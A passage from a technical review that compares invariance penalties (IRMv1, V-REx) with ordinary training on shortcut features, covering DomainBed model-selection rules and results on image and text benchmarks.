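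With second-order penalties, more data widened the range of strengths that remove the shortcut and keep the stable feature. These penalties damaged the stable feature at lower strengths with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192. The feature's true average was the same in all environments, but its sample averages differed by chance, which gave it an apparent sensitivity of 0.0286 with 256 examples and 0.00053 with 8,192. According to the threshold formula, MMD-mean would remove the stable feature at a strength of about 56 with the smaller samples and 3,000 with the larger ones. The shortcut's sensitivity was above 5 at both sample sizes, so a much lower strength was enough to remove it.

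The image test used MNIST digits with 25% label noise and a bright corner patch as the shortcut. Every network started from random weights and was trained with a constant penalty. The performance measure was AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

When all four environments contained the same digit images, V-REx with a penalty strength of 30,000 reduced the response to the patch to 0.6% of its ERM level. Its AUC for recognising the digit class was 0.974, almost the same as ERM's 0.977. When the patch's relation to the label was reversed, V-REx had an AUC of 0.735, compared with 0.215 for ERM. IRMv1 damaged digit recognition at lower penalty strengths than the most successful methods did.

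When each environment had different but closely matched images, the results were much worse. V-REx at a strength of 1,000 left 8.8% of the response to the patch and reached an AUC of only 0.545 under reversal. This fits the idea that chance differences between images make V-REx penalise useful features too. However, these environments also had only a quarter as many training images each, which may account for some of the difference.

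The loading formula is exact only for the product model with squared error and the explicit penalties above. For cross-entropy and other methods, the theory applies only near a threshold, where coefficients are small. It also takes the features as given and describes where training ends, so it does not predict whether a deep network will discover the digit. V-REx has its fourth-order form only when the null risks are equal across environments. If they differ in a way related to c, V-REx also has a second-order term, which can suppress or strengthen a feature.

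Penalising features one at a time can also remove stable combinations of them. In another simulation, two features contained the same background disturbance with opposite signs, so each was unstable but their sum was stable. A penalty based on each feature's own sensitivity destroyed this combination, while one based on their joint sensitivity preserved it. The joint penalty used the true sensitivities, which a finite set of training environments cannot determine without further assumptions about what makes the environments differ.

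## Results on benchmarks and real data

IRMv1 and V-REx depend on settings such as the penalty strength and the length of ERM pretraining. For many of their best-known results, researchers chose these settings using data from the test environment, which a real user would not have.

### Two sets of scores on Colored MNIST

The original Colored MNIST scores in the reversed environment are 17.1% for ERM, 66.9% for IRMv1 and 68.7% for V-REx, where a classifier that uses only the digit can reach at most 75%. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* uses strikethrough in its results table to mark scores that depend on tuning with the test environment.

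Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had also co-written the IRM paper, introduced the DomainBed test suite in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) to compare methods under equal conditions. For each method and test environment, DomainBed trains networks with 20 random combinations of settings and picks one by a fixed rule. The main rule picks the network with the highest accuracy on a held-out 20% of the images from each training environment. On Colored MNIST, ERM scored 52.0% and IRMv1 51.8%. The paper that introduced V-REx reports a score of 52.1% for it in the same suite.

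These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, because DomainBed tests on each of the three environments in turn and averages the results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) give separate scores in a larger version of the study, which covers fourteen methods, including V-REx:

| Test environment: how often colour matches the label | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 71.7 | 72.5 | 72.4 |
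| 80% | 72.9 | 73.3 | 72.9 |
| 10% (reversed) | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Average | 51.5 | 52.0 | 51.8 |

The first two rows are easy for ERM because their training data include the reversed environment. If colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, it matches 45% of the time overall and is almost useless. ERM therefore learns the digit without needing a penalty. Only the third row repeats the original test, and all three methods score the same there as a rule based on colour alone would.

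The selection rule explains why the penalties fail in the third row. In the two remaining training environments, a colour rule is right 85% of the time on average, while a perfect digit rule is right only 75% of the time. A network that has learned to ignore colour therefore scores lower than one that uses it. DomainBed draws penalty strengths between 0.1 and 100,000, so the search usually includes some settings weak enough to behave like ERM, and the selection rule picks one of those.

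DomainBed's second rule trains on all but one of the training environments and measures accuracy on the one left out. On Colored MNIST, this leaves a single environment for training. The variance of a single risk is zero, so the test provides no information about the right penalty strength for V-REx. With this rule, V-REx scored 10.1% in the reversed environment, ERM 10.0% and IRMv1 23.1% (standard error 10.7 points).

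The second rule also lowered ERM's accuracy in the other two test environments from above 70% to about 50%. This is probably because a network trained on one environment relies on colour and fails badly in the other, where the colours are reversed. A network that has learned nothing scores higher, at 50%, so the rule selects it.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call the third rule an oracle because it uses data from the test environment. They limit this advantage by evaluating only the final version of each of the 20 networks. Average accuracy on Colored MNIST then rises to 57.8% for ERM, 67.7% for IRMv1 and 67.0% for V-REx. In the first version of the study, they measured 30.0% for ERM and 65.2% for IRMv1 in the reversed environment alone. The penalty can therefore make a network ignore colour, but accuracy in the training environments does not show which penalty strength does so.

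DomainBed's main rule for choosing settings assumes that test data resemble training data. Defenders of the penalties can object that IRM is designed for cases where they don't. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge this assumption and don't claim that the rule is the right one, but they argue that a method is incomplete unless whoever proposes it also says how to choose its settings.

### Photographs, drawings and camera traps

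DomainBed also includes five collections of more realistic images. PACS and OfficeHome mix photographs with artwork and other styles, VLCS combines four photograph collections, Terra Incognita contains camera-trap pictures from four locations, and DomainNet covers 345 classes in six styles. In each cell of the table, the first number is the accuracy when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings with training environments, and the second is the accuracy when they used the test environment:

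| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5 / 77.6 | 78.5 / 76.9 | 78.3 / 78.1 |
| PACS | 85.5 / 86.7 | 83.5 / 84.5 | 84.9 / 87.2 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 / 66.4 | 64.3 / 63.0 | 66.4 / 65.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 / 53.0 | 47.6 / 50.5 | 46.4 / 51.4 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 / 41.3 | 33.9 / 28.0 | 33.6 / 30.1 |

Access to the test environment does not give the penalties a clear advantage here, as it does on Colored MNIST. The largest gain over ERM in the second set of numbers is half a percentage point, for V-REx on VLCS and PACS. Poor selection therefore cannot fully explain these results. Across all seven datasets, none of the thirteen alternatives beat ERM's average by more than one point, and no improvement was statistically significant. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend ERM or CORAL. CORAL had the highest average when they chose settings using the training environments.

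The choice of network affected accuracy more than the choice of penalty. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average accuracy on these five datasets by 3.7 points. The largest gain from either penalty in the table is 1.5 points, for IRMv1 on Terra Incognita, which is less than the standard error of ERM's score there (1.8).

On DomainNet, both penalties did much worse than ERM. Their results also varied much more between repetitions, with standard errors of about 3 to 5 points, compared with 0.1 for ERM. One possible cause is that a strong penalty stops the network from learning the 345 classes well even in training. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) lists such underfitting as one of four ways these methods fail. The other three are classes that cannot be separated in the test set, misalignment between training and test data, and a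 classifier that is not invariant.

The main defence of the penalties is that these datasets lack the kind of shift the penalties target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguish Colored MNIST, where the environment changes how the image relates to the label, from the rest of DomainBed, where it changes what the images look like but probably not which label is right for a given image. For example, a drawing of a dog has the same label as a photo of one. The shift in these other datasets is close to covariate shift with fully informative features, where IRM has no general theoretical advantage over ERM.

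This defence does not fully cover V-REx, because "Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation" argues that V-REx also helps under covariate shift. The defence also does not show that ERM ignores backgrounds on these datasets, since backgrounds clearly mislead classifiers at new camera-trap locations. But the datasets fail to meet other conditions too. Each split has only three training environments, or five for DomainNet, whereas there may be many spurious features. The styles may barely overlap. A fine-tuned ResNet-50 can also fit nearly all the labels in a small dataset such as PACS (about 10,000 images), and both penalties then shrink almost to zero. The scores alone don't show which of these problems matters most.

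Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question whether the datasets are realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few. They suggest medical images from different hospitals as a better test. On Camelyon17, a dataset of that kind, the penalties again improved little on ERM.

### Images with a known shortcut

If the missing shift explains the weak results, the penalties should do better on pictures in which a background or colour goes with the label and later stops doing so. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, compared IRM with ERM and several other methods on such data, using ResNet-50. Spawrious is a collection of synthetic dog pictures in which each breed tends to appear against certain backgrounds. Its easy version links each breed to one background, and its hard version links groups of breeds to groups of backgrounds. The table gives average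 accuracy and accuracy in the worst group, where a group is one combination of label and colour or background:

| Dataset | ERM: average / worst group | IRM: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 33.0 / 25.1 | 65.1 / 64.6 |
| Waterbirds | 62.9 / 23.7 | 89.2 / 84.4 |
| Spawrious, easy version | 91.0 / 84.1 | 93.0 / 86.2 |
| Spawrious, hard version | 77.4 / 54.9 | 64.7 / 35.2 |

The gains on the first two datasets are large, but the penalty may not account for all of them. Medina and colleagues trained ERM on randomly drawn examples, but trained IRM and the other environment-based methods on equal numbers of examples from each environment. On Waterbirds, four of the other environment-based methods had worst-group accuracies of 84.7% to 85.6%, slightly higher than IRM's. The sampling or the division into environments could therefore explain much of the improvement. The ERM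 baseline is also weak. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where Medina and colleagues had changed the group proportions, is 23.7%, far below the 74.9% that Roder and Schweighofer found on the standard version.

The result on the hard version of Spawrious is easier to attribute to IRM, because three other methods with the same sampling (MMD, CORAL and DANN) averaged 76.6% to 76.8%, close to ERM, while IRM scored about 12 points lower. Breed is visible in the picture, so the invariant features probably determine the label almost completely. In that case, theory does not predict that IRM will help, but it does not predict such a large loss either, so training difficulties are a more likely cause.

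Medina and colleagues also used a different selection rule, choosing the version of a network with the highest mean of average and worst-group accuracy. In the two-bit model of Colored MNIST, a colour rule is right 85% of the time on average in the original training environments but never right in the groups where colour misleads, so its mean is 42.5%. The digit rule is right 75% of the time in every group, so its mean is 75%. The selection rule can therefore be used to pick the better network without any data from the reversed environment.

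The drawback is that someone must first identify the shortcut and label it in the validation images. IRM needs only environment labels, and its appeal is that it can in principle remove shortcuts nobody has thought of. Once someone has labelled the shortcut, simpler methods can be used. Medina and colleagues' version of group DRO, which draws equally from every group, reached 86.0% in the worst Waterbirds group and 63.8% on Colored MNIST, about the same as IRM.

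### Natural and constructed environments in language

Results on text also depend on how researchers create the environments. Grunenwald and colleagues summarise the earlier work. On WILDS, a 2021 benchmark of naturally occurring shifts that includes text and images, IRM showed no consistent advantage over ordinary training. In the same year, Dranker, He and Belinkov studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, but did better when the researchers constructed environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

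Dividing the data by genre may leave a shortcut equally strong in every environment. For example, if negation words predict contradiction equally well in fiction and in government reports, comparing the two genres gives no reason to drop them. More examples from each genre would not help, because invariance methods can only remove a shortcut whose strength differs between environments.

Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this problem in their November 2026 study by constructing two environments for each shortcut. In one experiment, they inserted a word linked to the label before common words such as "the" and "of". The inserted word matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, and never matched it at test time. The table gives accuracies after the reversal for this shortcut and the other two kinds, with ERM first and IRMv1 second:

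| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News articles | Film descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label determines an inserted word | 11.7 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
| Shared cause | 50.1 / 63.8 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| Selection of examples | 54.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

This design meets several of the conditions under which IRM should work in theory. One main shortcut differs in strength between two environments. The label noise added in the inserted-word experiments keeps the text from determining the label. The classifier is linear, has 768 inputs and is trained on at least 70,000 texts, so it cannot memorise the noisy labels, which would make the penalty vanish.

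The study does not meet the condition on model selection, because the researchers tuned the penalty strength on the reversed data. Every strength they tried between 50 and 125 helped with most of the shortcuts, so IRMv1's advantage did not depend on finding one exact value. But on new texts from the training environments, IRMv1 was less accurate than ERM in all nine cases, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. DomainBed's main rule would therefore have chosen ERM over IRMv1 every time.

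They also varied the difference between the environments while keeping the average strength of the shortcut fixed. With no difference, IRMv1 behaved like ERM. A small difference was often enough for IRMv1 to start dropping the shortcut, and its accuracy after the reversal tended to rise as the difference grew.

### Shortcuts that survive

Inserted words such as "moon" and "sun" have little to do with book reviews, so a model loses little by ignoring them. Grunenwald and colleagues also tested two shortcuts more closely tied to the meaning of the text. The first comes from a collection of short biographies, where the task is to tell a mostly male profession from a mostly female one. The person's gender matched the typical gender of the profession in 99% of the biographies in one training environment and 80% in the other, but in none of the test biographies.

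Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRMv1. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies, where a classifier is more likely to rely on gender. In the hardest case, attorneys and paralegals, IRMv1 raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%. That is still slightly worse than guessing, so the classifier probably continued to use gender.

The association between gender and profession was natural, but Grunenwald and colleagues set its strength and flipped 25% of the training labels so that gender could compete with the rest of the text as a predictor. This created the partly informative features that IRM requires. In a separate single run with six professions, ERM was still 70.6% accurate when the association reversed, which suggests that the gender shortcut is much less harmful when the text clearly identifies the profession.

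The second test used film reviews that mention actors. In 5% of the training reviews, the researchers replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman, usually in positive reviews, or Adam Sandler, usually in negative ones. The name matched the review's sentiment every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. They then measured how many percentage points of accuracy a misleading name cost, compared with the original review:

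| Method and penalty strength | Overall test accuracy | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9 | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRMv1, 10 | 74.5 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRMv1, 50 | 73.2 | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| IRMv1, 75 | 72.6 | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| IRMv1, 100 | 70.4 | 14.8 | −5.1 |

No penalty strength removed the shortcut from both kinds of review. At a penalty strength of 75, the misleading name no longer affected positive reviews, but it still reduced accuracy on negative ones by 12.4 points. At 100, the effect on positive reviews reversed, and adding Adam Sandler's name made the classifier more likely to label them correctly. The average loss at this strength was 4.9 points, which makes the classifier look more invariant than it is because the opposite effects partly cancel. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that the language model had already learned different associations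 for the two names, and that a single penalty therefore weakened them at different rates.

Overall accuracy also understates the benefit. At a penalty strength of 100, IRMv1 was 3.5 points less accurate than ERM overall, because the test mixed original reviews with reviews where the name helped and reviews where it misled. On the misleading reviews alone, IRMv1 scored 67.1%, against 57.4% for ERM. Whether the stronger penalty is worthwhile therefore depends on how often misleading names occur in use.

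### When the source of a text predicts its label

Datasets often combine several sources with different proportions of each label. A classifier can then recognise the source from its style or abbreviations and use it to guess the label. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested eighteen methods, including IRM, on this problem in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*. They used clinical notes that may mention drug abuse (SHAC), hospital records labelled by mortality (MIMIC), and posts that may contain hate speech.

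In training, the positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and at test time this ratio reversed. Tan and colleagues chose settings by the accuracy in the worst group on validation data, where a group combines a source and a label. The table gives worst-group accuracies after the reversal, in per cent:

| Method | Drug abuse | Mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
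| ERM | 83 | 37 | 51 | 57 |
| IRM | 85 | 40 | 51 | 59 |
| Discarding examples to balance the groups | 87 | 47 | 61 | 65 |

IRM's gains over ERM were no larger than the variation between runs. Discarding examples until both labels were equally common in each source worked better, and it needs only the source and label of each training example. Tan and colleagues found broadly the same pattern with sex, race or text genre in place of the source.

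IRM is poorly suited to this problem when each source is an environment. For example, suppose 80% of the notes in one source and 20% in the other mention drug abuse. In both sources, a useful phrase appears in 80% of the notes that mention drug abuse and 20% of those that don't. A note containing the phrase then has a 94% probability of mentioning drug abuse in the first source and 50% in the second. The phrase is an equally reliable sign of the label in both sources, but IRM treats it as unstable because the best prediction from it differs.

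Balancing the labels within each source makes the probability 80% in both. Tan and colleagues want the prediction to be independent of the source once the label is known. IRM instead requires the label to be equally predictable from the features in every source. When label frequencies differ between sources, a predictor generally cannot meet both conditions unless it determines the label exactly. More data, more sources like these or a better penalty strength would not resolve this conflict.

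None of these three comparisons from 2026 includes V-REx. The best recent evidence for V-REx is the August 2026 experiment with a bright patch on handwritten digits. Both text studies concern classification. Grunenwald and colleagues leave open how IRM behaves when training also changes the language model. Such training could make interpolation a problem again.
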